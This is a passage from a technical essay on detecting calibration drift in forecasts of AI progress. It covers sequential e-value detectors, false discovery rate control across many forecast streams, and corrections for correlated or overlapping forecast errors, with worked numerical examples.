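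A long ARL is therefore better for an open-ended forecasting programme, whose managers can tolerate an occasional unnecessary review but need the detector to be as quick in the tenth year as in the first. The stricter guarantee suits a project with a fixed end, or a case where a single alarm has irreversible consequences, such as disbanding the panel.

### What counts as unchanged

So far the unchanged state has been perfect calibration, which few panels achieve. An analyst who insists on it will eventually receive alarms about biases too small to matter, but can instead tolerate a stated amount of bias. If the analyst accepts that "30%" events may happen up to 35% of the time, the sceptic bets against 35%, and a yes pays 0.5/0.35 ≈ 1.43 while a no pays 0.5/0.65 ≈ 0.77. These bets lose money on average for any true rate below 35%, and the ARL guarantee holds for all such rates.

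The tolerance makes real changes slower to detect. When the true rate rises to 50%, the tolerance lowers the average log-evidence per question from 0.087 to 0.047 and raises the rule-of-thumb delay from 79 to 146 questions. Five points of tolerance nearly double the wait for a 20-point change, so a small programme can use only a little. The right amount depends on how the forecasts are used. If a company would make the same safety plans at 35% as at 30%, it doesn't need an alarm for a rise from one to the other.

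Neither version distinguishes a constant bias from drift. If events that a panel puts at 30% have always happened 50% of the time, both will raise an alarm even though nothing has changed. One response is to correct the forecasts using the panel's earlier record, then monitor the corrected probabilities. Franck and colleagues do this with a neural network that decides whether a picture contains a vehicle or an animal. Its confidence scores were far too extreme on 10,000 test images, and their correction turns a score of 99% into a probability of about 66%. With only a few dozen past results, however, an analyst would estimate the correction poorly, and the error could trigger a false alarm.

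Another response is to compare each result with a running average of the panel's own errors. Franck and colleagues report that this method is common in research on machine-learning models, where it is called the Page–Hinkley test, and that it is mathematically equivalent to CUSUM apart from its use of the running average. The average usually includes the current observation. They think it more reasonable to leave the current observation out, but even then a slow drift will shift the average, which partly hides the drift.

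In their July 2026 paper, Saha and Ramdas deal with the unknown starting point by running a separate Shiryaev–Roberts sum of bets against each constant rate the panel's "30%" events might have had, such as 30%, 40% or 50%. They raise an alarm when the smallest sum reaches the threshold. If the true rate has always been 40%, the bets against 40% are fair, so the smallest sum stays low and the ARL guarantee holds. If the rate moves from 40% to 60%, no constant rate fits the whole record, and all the sums eventually become large.

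This detector comes closest to the definition of calibration drift, since it responds to a change and ignores a constant bias. The analyst also doesn't need to say in advance whether the rate will rise or fall. However, the detector must estimate the old rate from the data, so it can't distinguish a panel whose calibration changes after its first few questions from one with a constant bias. The results on delay assume a long period before the change, and the main version assumes independent, identically distributed observations on each side of it. Real panels give many different probabilities, so an analyst would have to express the constant bias in a form that applies to all of them, such as a fixed multiple of the odds. Saha and Ramdas list other work from 2026, including sharper theory for averages of bounded data and methods for estimating when a detected change took place.

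### Direction, size and shape of the change

With a one-sided detector, a sceptic bets only that events will happen more often than forecast, or only that they will happen less often. One side is enough for a developer that fears its forecast dates for dangerous capabilities are too late, but a research institute that wants to detect any loss of calibration needs both. The institute can average two one-sided detectors, just as a sceptic can split the stake in a plain test. As in the plain test, this requires about eight more questions in the running example.

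The same averaging handles uncertainty about the size of the change. A sceptic could divide the money equally between bets on 40%, 50% and 70%. Compared with a single bet on the true rate, this adds about 3 questions to the rule-of-thumb delay if the true rate is 70%, about 13 if it is 50% and nearly 50 if it is 40%. In the 40% case, though, a detector using only the 70% bet would probably detect so small a change only by luck. The basketball detectors averaged 69 bets for wins and losses and 190 for scores. Shin and colleagues warn that using the largest of the detectors instead of the average does not generally produce a valid e-detector.

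Forecasts can also go wrong by becoming too extreme. Franck and colleagues describe bias and overconfidence together with the formula

g(x) = δxᵞ / (δxᵞ + (1 − x)ᵞ)

where x is the stated probability and g(x) is the suspected true one. The number δ multiplies the odds, and γ stretches or compresses them. If δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, a stated 90% really means 75%, and a stated 10% really means 25%. A sceptic who bets on these values profits if the panel becomes overconfident, even when its misses in the two directions cancel out. The method uses only the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so it works for a panel of people as well as for a neural network.

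### Sliding windows

Many monitoring systems use a simpler method. They recalculate calibration error over the most recent results and raise an alarm if it is too large. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a typical example, a design for hospital ward software that measures calibration error over a rolling window and triggers recalibration if the error stays beyond a preset tolerance.

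Suppose an analyst tracks the latest 40 questions forecast at 30% and raises an alarm when 18 or more of the events have happened. If the true rate rises to 50%, the expected number in the window climbs from 12 to 20 as new results replace old ones, passing 18 after 30 questions. That seems faster than Shiryaev–Roberts. But any single window has about a 3% chance of a false alarm, and the chance builds up with repeated checks, as it does under the five-of-ten rule. The workshop paper *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* argues that researchers often judge drift detectors by how well they detect artificial shifts and overlook the false alarms that accumulate under continuous monitoring until staff stop paying attention to the alerts.

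Choosing the window's length is also difficult. Chance moves the average over 40 such questions by about seven percentage points, so a lasting bias of five points may never stand out. A window of 160 halves the noise but takes four times as long to fill. CUSUM needs no fixed window because it accumulates evidence from every question since its running sum was last reset to zero, which may have been 5 questions ago or 200.

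Adaptive windows are meant to avoid this problem by changing length. *Driftage*, which describes a drift-detection system, explains the best-known method, ADWIN. The algorithm divides recent data into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it reports drift and discards the older part. Because it compares two periods of the record, a constant bias does not cause an alarm.

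### Drift detection in clinical risk models

Hospitals have more experience with calibration drift than anyone in AI forecasting. They use statistical models to predict, for instance, a patient's chance of dying within 30 days, and these models go out of date as treatments and patients change. The review *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* reports that EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of heart surgery, quickly became outdated because patients' outcomes were improving so fast. In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) used seven methods to build models from 2006 hospital admissions, to study whether the choice of method affects how calibration deteriorates.

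Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020) built a drift detector in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*. It keeps a running calibration curve, which relates predicted risk to observed risk, and adjusts the curve slightly as each new outcome arrives. An adaptive window tracks the distance between the predictions and the curve, and raises an alarm when miscalibration increases. The detector also provides a set of recent patients that may be suitable for updating the model. In simulations, these sets consisted mainly of patients from after the drift began, so they also indicated when it began. The paper reports accurate detection in simulations and case studies.

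Franck and colleagues describe the method as limited to logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes, but Davis and colleagues present it as suitable for models built with many kinds of learning algorithm. If Davis and colleagues are right, the method could in principle be used for forecasting panels.

Detection is harder when calibration changes in more than one way. Physician's Weekly summarises a simulation, based on deaths after lung transplants, that compared two detection methods. One refitted the model to recent patients and looked for changes in its coefficients. The other examined how outcomes related to the original predictions. Neither did well when two parameters changed at once.

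The greatest obstacle to applying this experience to AI forecasts is the shortage of data. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models that predicted whether COVID-19 patients would survive. It discusses the same tradeoff between short windows, which follow change quickly, and long ones, which contain enough data, and uses a window of 2,000 patients. Physician's Weekly reports that the window moved forward 500 patients at a time through the records of 34,912 people admitted between March 2020 and May 2022, and that the models stayed well calibrated through successive waves of the pandemic. That result reflects repeated updating as well as monitoring, and each patient's outcome was known within 28 days. At the pace of the Metaculus tournament, a window of 2,000 outcomes would take almost 120 years to fill.

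## False alarms when many forecasts are watched at once

A monitoring programme rarely has only one stream. An institute that separates benchmark scores from company revenue and computing power, and experts from superforecasters, can soon have forty. Suppose the forecasts in all forty are perfectly calibrated and an analyst runs an independent test at the 5% level on each. The chance of at least one false positive is

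1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%

Continuous detectors have the same problem. Suppose forty independent detectors each check their stream once a month, and each has an ARL of 200 months, or almost 17 years. If the risk is constant, each detector has a 1-in-200 chance of a false alarm every month, and the chance of at least one among the forty is 1 − 0.995^40 ≈ 18%. The first false alarm therefore comes after about 5.5 months on average. Within five years, about ten of the forty will have raised at least one.

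### Three ways to count false reports

With many streams, the analyst has to say which streams have changed, and some entries on that list may be wrong. There are three common ways to measure the error:

- The family-wise error rate is the probability that at least one reported change is false.
- The expected number of false reports is the average count of wrong entries on the list.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported changes that are false. An empty list counts as a share of zero.

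The right error measure depends on what people do with the list. A developer that would rewrite its whole safety plan because of a single reported change needs a low family-wise error rate. If each report leads to a review that takes an analyst a week, the expected number of false reports is also the expected number of weeks wasted. The FDR suits an institute that publishes a list of categories in which its forecasts have become unreliable. Readers can still use a list of ten with one wrong entry, but a list whose only entry is wrong is worthless. These count as errors of 10% and 100% under the FDR.

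When no stream has changed, the FDR equals the family-wise error rate, because every report is false and the false share is 100% whenever there is a report.

### Why a finite run length rules out a low FDR at every alarm

Ideally, the false discovery rate (FDR) would stay below some limit, such as 10%, no matter when someone stopped to read the list of flagged forecasts. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no procedure with a finite average run length (ARL) can achieve this, because its worst-case FDR is 100%.

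Suppose no forecast's calibration ever changes. If the ARL is finite, a false alarm is still certain to occur eventually, so someone who stops at the first alarm will always end up with a list of flagged forecasts, and every flag on it will be false. A stricter threshold only delays this result, even if the first false alarm takes 10,000 observations on average. The worst-case family-wise error rate is one for the same reason.

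Waiting for the first alarm is common, because most people look at a monitoring report only after an alarm.

One option is to use a procedure whose average run length to a false alarm is infinite. Halme and Koivunen (2026) explain in their overview, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, that a procedure that keeps the worst-case false discovery rate below 10% indefinitely can have at most a 10% chance of ever reporting a change if none occurs. They add that existing procedures of this kind use thresholds that rise over time, so they can be very slow to detect a late change.

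### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead let the permitted error grow with the length of monitoring. Their measure, error over patience (EOP), is

EOP = worst case of (error rate when monitoring stops) / (expected monitoring time)

The error rate can be any of the three above. The worst case covers every stopping rule with a finite expected duration and every set of change times. If the EOP is at most α, any stopping rule that takes B months or less on average has an error rate of at most α × B. To keep the error rate at or below q, a user therefore sets α = q/B.

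Limiting the EOP for the FDR to α also guarantees an ARL of at least 1/α, and the limit still applies after some streams have changed. Suppose an institute reviews its panel only when five streams are on the list, and at most two streams ever drift. At least three of the five reports must then be false, a share of 3/5, so the expected wait for such a list is at least 3/(5α), which is 360 months when α = 1/600 per month.

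The limit on the FDR rises steadily, from 10% over five years to 20% over ten, and after fifty years it reaches 100% and is no longer a limit. It also applies to an average over many possible histories, so a particular list can contain a much larger share of errors.

### Two procedures that limit it

Both procedures start with an e-detector for each of the K streams, such as the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, in which the sceptic receives one new unit of money every month. The procedures differ in how they turn the K values into a list.

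The procedure for the FDR, e-d-BH, adapts a method that Benjamini and Hochberg introduced for ordinary tests in 1995. Each month, the analyst

1. ranks the detector values from largest to smallest;
2. finds the largest number r for which the value in place r is at least K/(αr);
3. reports the top r streams, or none if no r qualifies.

The other procedure, e-d-Bonferroni, reports every stream whose value is at least K/β, regardless of the other streams' values. It keeps the expected number of false reports to at most β times the expected monitoring time.

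With 40 streams and α = 1/600, e-d-BH requires a value of at least 24,000 to report one stream, 12,000 each to report two, and 8,000 each to report three. Suppose the three highest values are 20,000, 13,000 and 7,000. e-d-BH reports the top two because both are above 12,000. With β also at 1/600, e-d-Bonferroni reports nothing because no value reaches 24,000.

It may seem suspicious that evidence about one stream makes it easier to report another. The justification is that the FDR concerns a share, and a longer list dilutes each error. Suppose e-d-BH reports N streams. Each one's value M is at least K/(αN), which means that

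1/N ≤ αM/K

Each false report adds 1/N to the false share, so that share is at most α/K times the sum of the unchanged streams' detector values. There are at most K unchanged streams, and each one's detector value has an expectation no greater than the expected monitoring time. The FDR is therefore at most α times the expected monitoring time.

This proof does not need independent streams, although every bet must be fair given what is known from all the streams together, a harder condition to meet when streams are correlated. It also shows that the FDR is often lower than the budget, because a stream can produce a false report only before it changes. If half of the 40 streams drift after 12 months and monitoring lasts 60 months, the limit is

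(20 × 12 + 20 × 60) / (40 × 600) = 6%

instead of 10%.

### What forty streams would cost

Suppose an institute monitors 40 streams for 60 months and accepts an FDR of 10%, so α = 0.1/60 = 1/600. The table uses the earlier rule of thumb to estimate the detection delay for forecasts of 30%.

| Streams that drift | Value each must reach | Resolutions per stream, if the true rate becomes 50% | If it becomes 70% |
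|---|---|---|---|
| The only stream monitored | 600 | 73 | 19 |
| One of 40 | 24,000 | 116 | 30 |
| Ten of 40 | 2,400 | 89 | 23 |
| All 40 | 600 | 73 | 19 |

If one question resolves in each stream every month, detecting the 20-point shift takes longer than the planned 60 months in every row. The rule of thumb overstates these delays, and Shiryaev–Roberts would probably shorten them by about 30 questions. Detection would then take a little over 40 months for a stream monitored alone, but still about 85 months for one drifting stream among 40. The institute would be well protected against false reports but would probably miss the drift. Only the 40-point shift is large enough to detect comfortably within the planned period.

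Even this example assumes more data than is realistic. At the pace of the Metaculus AI Progress tournament, each of the 40 streams would receive about one result every two years.

Giving the sceptic a single unit in instalments, as for one stream, removes the 60-month limit. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that the e-BH rule then keeps the FDR within budget at every stopping time. The threshold for a lone stream is only 40/0.1 = 400, but a bet that starts in month n receives 1/(n(n + 1)) of a unit, so it has to grow by a factor of 400n(n + 1). This factor is below 24,000 for drift that begins in the first seven months, but reaches 260,000 for drift that begins in month 25. Growing by 260,000 takes about 143 questions, compared with 116 for 24,000. Instalments are therefore the better choice when the project is short or drift is expected early.

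### Reports on fixed dates

An institute that publishes its list every 31 December, whatever the detectors show, can use a weaker guarantee because it needs a low FDR on that date but not at the first alarm.

Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, developed a method for controlling the false discovery rate when monitoring many streams, such as data from different hospitals. They run a CUSUM chart for each stream and calculate the p-value of its current height. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest of N p-values is at most iq/N, where q is the target false discovery rate, and flags the streams with the i smallest p-values. Their proof that the method controls this rate requires independent streams.

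A factory can stop a faulty machine and restart its chart at zero, but a hospital keeps treating patients after an alarm. Gandy and Lau therefore let the chart continue after an alarm and cap its height so that it can fall again quickly. In their illustration, the fault lasts from time 20 to time 60. The capped chart signals from 33 to 66, while an uncapped one keeps signalling until 86. Like hospitals, forecasting panels keep working after an alarm and may correct themselves.

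Lee, Chen and Li (2025), in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, remove the need for independence. They divide each Shiryaev–Roberts value by the time elapsed, which turns it into an e-value, and find the largest r for which the r-th highest e-value is at least K/(αr), where α is now the FDR limit itself. With 40 streams and an FDR limit of 10%, a lone stream must reach a Shiryaev–Roberts value of 4,800 in month 12 and 24,000 in month 60. This requirement is easier to meet than e-d-BH's before month 60 and harder afterwards. Their method also lets streams join and leave, which would suit AI benchmarks that soon become too easy. The choice of streams may depend on past results but not on future ones, so maintainers would break this condition if they retired a benchmark because they had private news of a record score.

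Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared these approaches in simulations with 100 independent streams, a 5% error budget and 400 time points. The changes were shifts of half a standard deviation.

| Method | Chance of any false report, if nothing changes | Time to identify 80% of 10 changed streams | Time to identify 80% of 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors, with no allowance for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
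| Lee and colleagues' basic method | 6% | 77 | 68 |
| e-d-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |

Each separate detector had at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, but in almost every run without a change, at least one detector raised one. With 50 changed streams, e-d-BH and e-d-Bonferroni both made their first report about 30 observations after the change. The advantage of e-d-BH is in identifying the rest of the changed streams.

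When nothing had changed, the list from Gandy and Lau's method contained a false report about 5% of the time on each of the three dates that Dandapanthula and Ramdas checked. When they stopped at the first non-empty list, however, 91% of runs ended in a false report. Dividing the permitted error by 400 fixed this, but with 50 changed streams the first report then came after 38 or 39 observations, compared with 29 for e-d-BH. An institute that calls a meeting as soon as a category appears on the list should therefore not rely on a guarantee that holds only for dates fixed in advance.

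### Bayesian procedures and clearing streams

Bayesian procedures start from a prior, a set of probabilities for when each stream will change, if ever. They then report the streams that have probably changed, given the data. Halme and Koivunen point out that these procedures limit the false discovery rate on average over the prior, which is weaker than limiting it for every pattern of changes.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested two such procedures. The prior gave each stream a 50% chance of never changing, and otherwise put the change after about 100 observations on average. When the data followed this prior, the first procedure made its first report after 26 observations, half as many as e-d-BH needed, and its FDR was about 4%. When no stream changed, it made a false report in 95% of runs. The second procedure made a false report in only 3% of those runs, but it was slower than e-d-BH when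 changes came later than the prior suggested. Forecasting panels have no long record of past drift from which to estimate a prior, so relying on the first procedure's speed would be risky.

Some projects also want to clear streams so that they can stop collecting data on them. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) describes a method that gives each stream an upper boundary for rejecting its hypothesis and a lower one for accepting it. The method limits both the FDR and the false nondiscovery rate, which here is the expected share of cleared streams that are miscalibrated. The second rate matters more to a developer that fears being caught unprepared. The method comes from settings such as clinical trials, where researchers may stop measuring one outcome while continuing with others. It could settle whether each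 stream has been calibrated so far, but it can't replace a change detector, because a stream that passes may drift later.

### A single alarm for the whole programme

Sometimes it is enough to know that something has changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe a simple pooled alarm that goes off when the sum of all detector values reaches K/α. In the 40-stream example, the sum has to reach 24,000, which could come from ten streams averaging 2,400. Detector values are never negative, so opposite biases in different categories cannot cancel in the sum, provided each stream's bets cover both directions.

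Multiplying the streams' evidence together detects widespread drift much faster. Suppose all 40 streams move from 30% to 50% together and their errors are independent. Their combined evidence grows by 40 × 0.087 ≈ 3.5 a month on the log scale and reaches 600 in about two months, compared with 73 months for each stream alone. But if only ten streams drift, the bets on those ten gain 0.9 a month while the bets on the other 30 lose 2.5, and the alarm may never come.

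More elaborate methods are designed to work in both cases, for example by assuming that each stream has some fixed probability of being affected. Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared three pooled methods with e-d-BH on 50 streams, with thresholds set for an ARL of about 1,000. When a shift of 0.4 standard deviations affected half of the streams, the pooled methods took 8 or 9 observations to detect it and e-d-BH took 27. When the shift affected five streams, the pooled methods took between 34 and 44 observations and e-d-BH took 44. Two of the three pooled methods had about a 9% chance of a false alarm before the change, compared with 3% for e-d-BH.

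Halme and Koivunen found a similar pattern when they spread a change of fixed total size over 1, 25, 50 or all of 100 streams. Methods designed for a few affected streams detected the change fastest when few streams changed, but lost that advantage as more did. A major new AI model can raise scores on many benchmarks at once, so a pooled alarm is a sensible addition to a forecasting programme. However, a pooled alarm does not justify attributing the change to the stream with the highest value unless that stream has enough evidence of its own.

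### How finely to split the questions

Dividing a panel's questions into more categories delays the detection of drift, because the threshold rises with the number of streams and each stream receives fewer results. The higher threshold adds less delay than the slower flow of results. In the 30%-against-50% example, doubling the number of streams raises the threshold enough to require about eight more questions. Halving the flow of results doubles the wait in months.

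On the other hand, a stream that covers many categories can hide a problem that affects only one of them. In the table, a panel has 20 resolutions a month, all forecast at 30%, and α is again 1/600. The true rate rises to 50%, either for every question or only for one category that contains a quarter of them. The analyst enters each month's results as one batch, and the errors are independent.

| Streams | Months to detect drift in all questions | Months to detect drift in a quarter of them |
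|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 55 |
| 4 | 15 | 18 |
| 20 | 73 | 89 |
| 25: the whole panel, 4 categories and 20 subcategories | 6 | 22 |

With a single stream, drift in a quarter of the questions raises the overall rate only from 30% to 35%. Detecting it takes 55 months even if the sceptic bets on exactly 35%, and a sceptic who bets on 50% will lose money. With four streams that match the real division, detection takes 18 months. Splitting each category into five subcategories makes detection far slower in both cases.

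The last row shows the same questions monitored at three levels of detail at once. This raises the threshold for a lone stream to 15,000, but the broadest streams still receive plenty of results, so the times in both columns are close to the best. The streams can overlap because e-d-BH does not require independence. For a small programme, using all three levels seems better than guessing which one is right.

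Splitting forecasts into streams is most useful when there is reason to expect different errors, as in the Metaculus tournament, where forecasts were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power. But that tournament had only 69 resolved questions, and detecting a 20-point shift takes 73 even in a single stream. With so little data, an analyst can justify two or three streams at most.

### Categories chosen after seeing the misses

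Multiplicity is most misleading when it doesn't show up in the calculation. Suppose an analyst notices in a panel's results that it did badly on questions about coding agents, and tests only those. Five of ten events forecast at 20% have happened, which gives a p-value of 0.03. The calculation includes only one test, even though the analyst chose the category because of its misses.

Suppose the panel's questions fall into 40 categories of ten, and every question is forecast at 20%. Even if the panel is perfectly calibrated, there is a 74% chance that five or more events happen in at least one category, so finding such a category is no evidence of drift. The analyst can correct for the search by multiplying the p-value by 40, or by requiring an e-value 40 times as high. This works only if the 40 categories were the only candidates. But people can also group questions by company, author, month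 or wording, and nobody can count the groupings they would have noticed if the misses had fallen differently.

The selection can also happen without any one person making it. If forty groups each monitor one panel and only the groups with alarms publish, readers see only alarms.

Choosing the error level α after seeing the data does less harm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that, for a fixed stopping rule, the share of alarms that are false, divided by the chosen α, still averages no more than the expected monitoring time. Their result covers only streams that the analyst defined before seeing the data.

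A category that looks suspicious because of past misses can still be worth monitoring if the analyst starts its detector at zero and counts only questions that resolve afterwards, so that the old misses don't count as evidence. The method of Lee and colleagues allows such additions because past results may influence which streams are added. Its threshold depends on the largest number of streams that can be active at once, so the analyst should set that number high enough at the start to leave room for new ones. In the running example, raising it from 40 to 50 adds fewer than three questions to the delay.

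## When forecast errors are not independent

Many of the waiting times and false-alarm rates in the earlier examples assume that one forecast's error gives no information about the next. AI forecasts often break this assumption. A panel that fails to foresee a strong new model will probably miss on several benchmarks, and an analyst who counts each miss as separate evidence will overstate the evidence that the panel is poorly calibrated.

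### Where the dependence comes from

Overlapping horizons make forecast errors dependent even when a panel forecasts only one quantity. Suppose a panel forecasts a benchmark score twelve months ahead every month. The January and February forecasts share eleven months of unforeseen events. If each month's surprise adds an independent amount of the same typical size to the error, the two errors have a correlation of 11/12, or about 0.92. Forecasts made six months apart still have a correlation of 0.5. Five years of monthly forecasts then contain about as much information as five independent ones.

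A single event can affect the answers to questions on different subjects. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who, in September 2024, answers questions about American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election, so a few correct guesses determine the forecaster's score, however many questions there are. For AI forecasts, the event might be the release of a new model or a ban on chip exports.

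Benchmark scores can also rise together without any single dramatic event. Commenting on the five benchmarks in the survey for 2025, Epoch AI notes that models' scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are quite correlated with their scores on the other three, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying capability. The correlation between forecast errors may be lower, because forecasters who correctly predicted the general improvement would make only errors specific to each benchmark. But if they misjudge it, all their benchmark forecasts will tend to be wrong in the same direction. AI Digest (2025) also found that respondents' answers to most of the survey's questions were positively correlated, so people who were too cautious about one measure were probably too cautious about others.

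### The o3 announcement

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI's o3 announcement in December raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. According to AI Digest, this was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

Epoch AI says that median was "around 30% below" the final result of 40.7%. It must mean percentage points, which puts the median at about 11%, because a median 30% lower in relative terms would have been 28%, which is above o3's score.

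The same announcement included o3's score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, up from a previous best of 55%. AI Digest later decided not to count this score because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem, but respondents who answered after the announcement had already seen it.

Using the panel's median avoids counting the announcement once for every respondent. But the errors on the mathematics and software questions are still dependent, because both questions were open when the announcement came.

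### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent results that would give an average as precise as the one from the correlated results. If n residuals each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, then

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

and the effective sample size is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). For 30 questions with a correlation of 0.3, this is 30/9.7, or about three.

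| Correlation between each pair | Effective size of 30 questions | Effective size of 200 questions | Limit for any number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 200 | none |
| 0.05 | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Suppose a calibrated panel gives 30% to each of 30 questions, and 15 of the events happen instead of the expected 9. The chance of 15 or more happening is about 2% if the outcomes are independent, but roughly 25% if they have a correlation of 0.3.

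Adding periods increases the effective sample size much more than adding questions about the same period, which barely changes it. If the 30 questions fall into ten periods of three questions each, and only questions in the same period are correlated, the effective sample size is 30/1.6, or about 19.

The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, and a short record is not enough to estimate it reliably. Within a single period, a shared shock pushes all the residuals in the same direction, so the analyst cannot distinguish it from bias. To estimate the correlation, the analyst has to measure how much the average residual varies between periods. With five periods, a 95% confidence interval for the variance of that average runs from about a third of the estimate to eight times as much.

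A shared shock can also make an unchanged forecaster appear to drift. Paleka and colleagues point out that forecasters can improve their chances of topping a ranking by treating an uncertain election as settled. Suppose a strong new model has a 50% chance of appearing each year, and every question that year resolves yes if it appears and no if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 every year. One who always says 90% scores 0.01 in years when the model appears and 0.81 in years when it doesn't. The second forecaster is overconfident throughout, but a good year followed by a bad one could easily be mistaken for a sudden loss of calibration.

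### Multiplying and averaging e-values

In the running example, the panel forecasts 30% and the sceptic bets on 50%, so each question that resolves yes has an e-value of 5/3. If one model release makes twelve questions resolve yes, the product of their e-values is 459, far above the alarm threshold of 20, but their average is only 1.67.

The product is misleading here. Suppose the release had a 30% chance of happening, and all twelve questions would have resolved no without it. The panel's forecasts would then be perfectly calibrated, but the product would still have a 30% chance of reaching 459. Its expected value would be about 138, while a valid e-value has an expected value of at most 1.

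Averaging is valid under any dependence because the expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values. If each of the twelve e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so does their average. Their product can have an expected value above 1 if they are dependent.

Averaging greatly reduces the test's power. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the average of any number of bets that each pay at most 5/3 will never reach 20. The analyst has to average within each period and then multiply the averages from successive periods. In the table, the panel answers twelve questions at the start of each quarter, and all of them resolve at the end of the quarter. The panel forecasts 30% and the true rate is 50%.

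| Relation between the twelve questions | Quarters to reach 20 if everything is multiplied | Quarters to reach 20 if each quarter is averaged first |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 18 |
| One event settles all twelve | not valid | 34 |

Averaging therefore makes detection six times slower if the questions are independent. Bolder bets recover some of the lost speed, because averaging reduces the effect of each losing bet. If the sceptic bets on 70% instead of 50%, they reach 20 in about ten quarters with twelve independent questions a quarter. But if one event settles all twelve, the same bets make no progress on average. An analyst who doesn't know how strong the dependence is should keep the bets moderate.

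### Which dependence invalidates a product

A product of e-values remains valid even when outcomes are dependent, if the panel makes each forecast after seeing the earlier outcomes and the forecast is calibrated given those outcomes. For example, if one strong model makes another more likely, the product is still valid as long as the panel raises its next forecast accordingly.

Trouble starts when forecasts overlap and the analyst treats their outcomes as separate bets. Suppose that in January a panel gives 30% to questions A and B, and that the same event will settle both. A resolves yes in June and B is due to resolve in July. By then B is certain to resolve yes, but the bet on it still has January's odds, so its expected payout is 5/3 instead of 1. The panel has made no mistake, since it could not have known in January how A would resolve. The expected value of the product is

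0.3 × (5/3)² + 0.7 × (5/7)² ≈ 1.19

If the correlation ρ between the two outcomes is weaker, the value is about 1 + 0.19ρ. The excess over 1 is small for two bets but grows to 138 for twelve fully dependent bets.

By the same formula, the expected product of two bets in the same direction exceeds 1 only if the correlation is positive. If two questions are about whether different companies will hold the top score on the same date, a yes for one makes a yes for the other less likely, so the expected product falls below 1. The effect is reversed if the sceptic bets that one event will happen more often than forecast and the other less often, so positive correlation then lowers the expected product.

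Arnold and colleagues build the same distinction into their definition of calibration. For forecasts made h steps ahead, each PIT value must be uniformly distributed given the PIT values available at the time of the forecast. The definition allows any dependence between PIT values less than h steps apart, so a cluster of similar errors from overlapping forecasts is not by itself evidence of miscalibration.

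### Splitting overlapping forecasts into separate series

Forecasts that overlap can still contribute to a valid test if the analyst multiplies only those that do not overlap with one another. For monthly forecasts with a twelve-month horizon, h is 12, and the method of Arnold and colleagues works as follows:

1. Split the record into twelve interleaved series, one for each calendar month. The January series contains the forecasts made in January 2025, January 2026 and so on, each of which resolves before the panel makes the next.
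2. Multiply the e-values within each series.
3. Average the twelve products.

The analyst can compare this average with the usual threshold of 20 on a date fixed in advance. Being able to raise an alarm at any time requires more, for a reason Henzi and Ziegel explain in terms of bets. An analyst who stops in June still has eleven forecasts open. The sceptic has already bet on them and can't withdraw the bets, although the news up to June may strongly suggest how they will turn out. The ordinary guarantee applies to the average after the open forecasts have resolved, which takes another eleven months.

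To avoid the wait, Arnold and colleagues take the highest value that each series has reached so far, average these maxima, and multiply the threshold by e × log(h). Here e is the constant 2.718 and the logarithm is natural. The reciprocal of each maximum is a p-value that allows for repeated looks, and the extra factor covers the worst possible dependence between the series. For h = 12 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold becomes

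20 × 2.718 × log(12) ≈ 135

| Horizon in steps | Threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 38 |
| 3 | 60 |
| 6 | 97 |
| 12 | 135 |

Henzi and Ziegel use a different correction, which raises the alarm threshold much less when no bet can lose very much. Each series has at most one open bet, and in the running example a losing bet still pays 5/7. The average of the current products therefore cannot fall below 5/7 of its present value when the open forecasts resolve, and raising the threshold from 20 to 20 × 7/5 = 28 allows for this. But Arnold and colleagues warn that the correction can be very conservative if payouts can come close to zero. For PIT values, the payout 0.5 + z needs a threshold of 40, and the payout 2z would never raise an alarm because it can fall to zero.

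Even with the lower threshold, a small programme would learn very little. Each of its twelve series receives one result a year, so by the rule of thumb, a shift from 30% to 50% would take 38 years to reach the threshold of 28 and 56 years to reach 135. Lucky results in some series would trigger the alarm sooner, but it would probably still take decades.

The published comparisons show the same pattern, although they use far more data. Henzi and Ziegel simulated forecasts one, two and three steps ahead and compared their e-values with the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard test of whether two forecasters differ in average score. The e-values had less power than the test at one step, and the gap widened at two and three. The test was valid in this simulation because the process was stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour stayed the same over time. The e-values do not need that assumption.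 In the German weather study by Arnold and colleagues, the evidence was also generally weaker for forecasts two and three days ahead than for one day ahead.

A new panel can do better by including questions that do not overlap. If the panel answers a one-month question every month, after the previous one has resolved, the analyst can multiply all the e-values and use the ordinary threshold. This tests only short-range calibration, but it provides twelve usable results a year in a single series, instead of one in each of twelve series.

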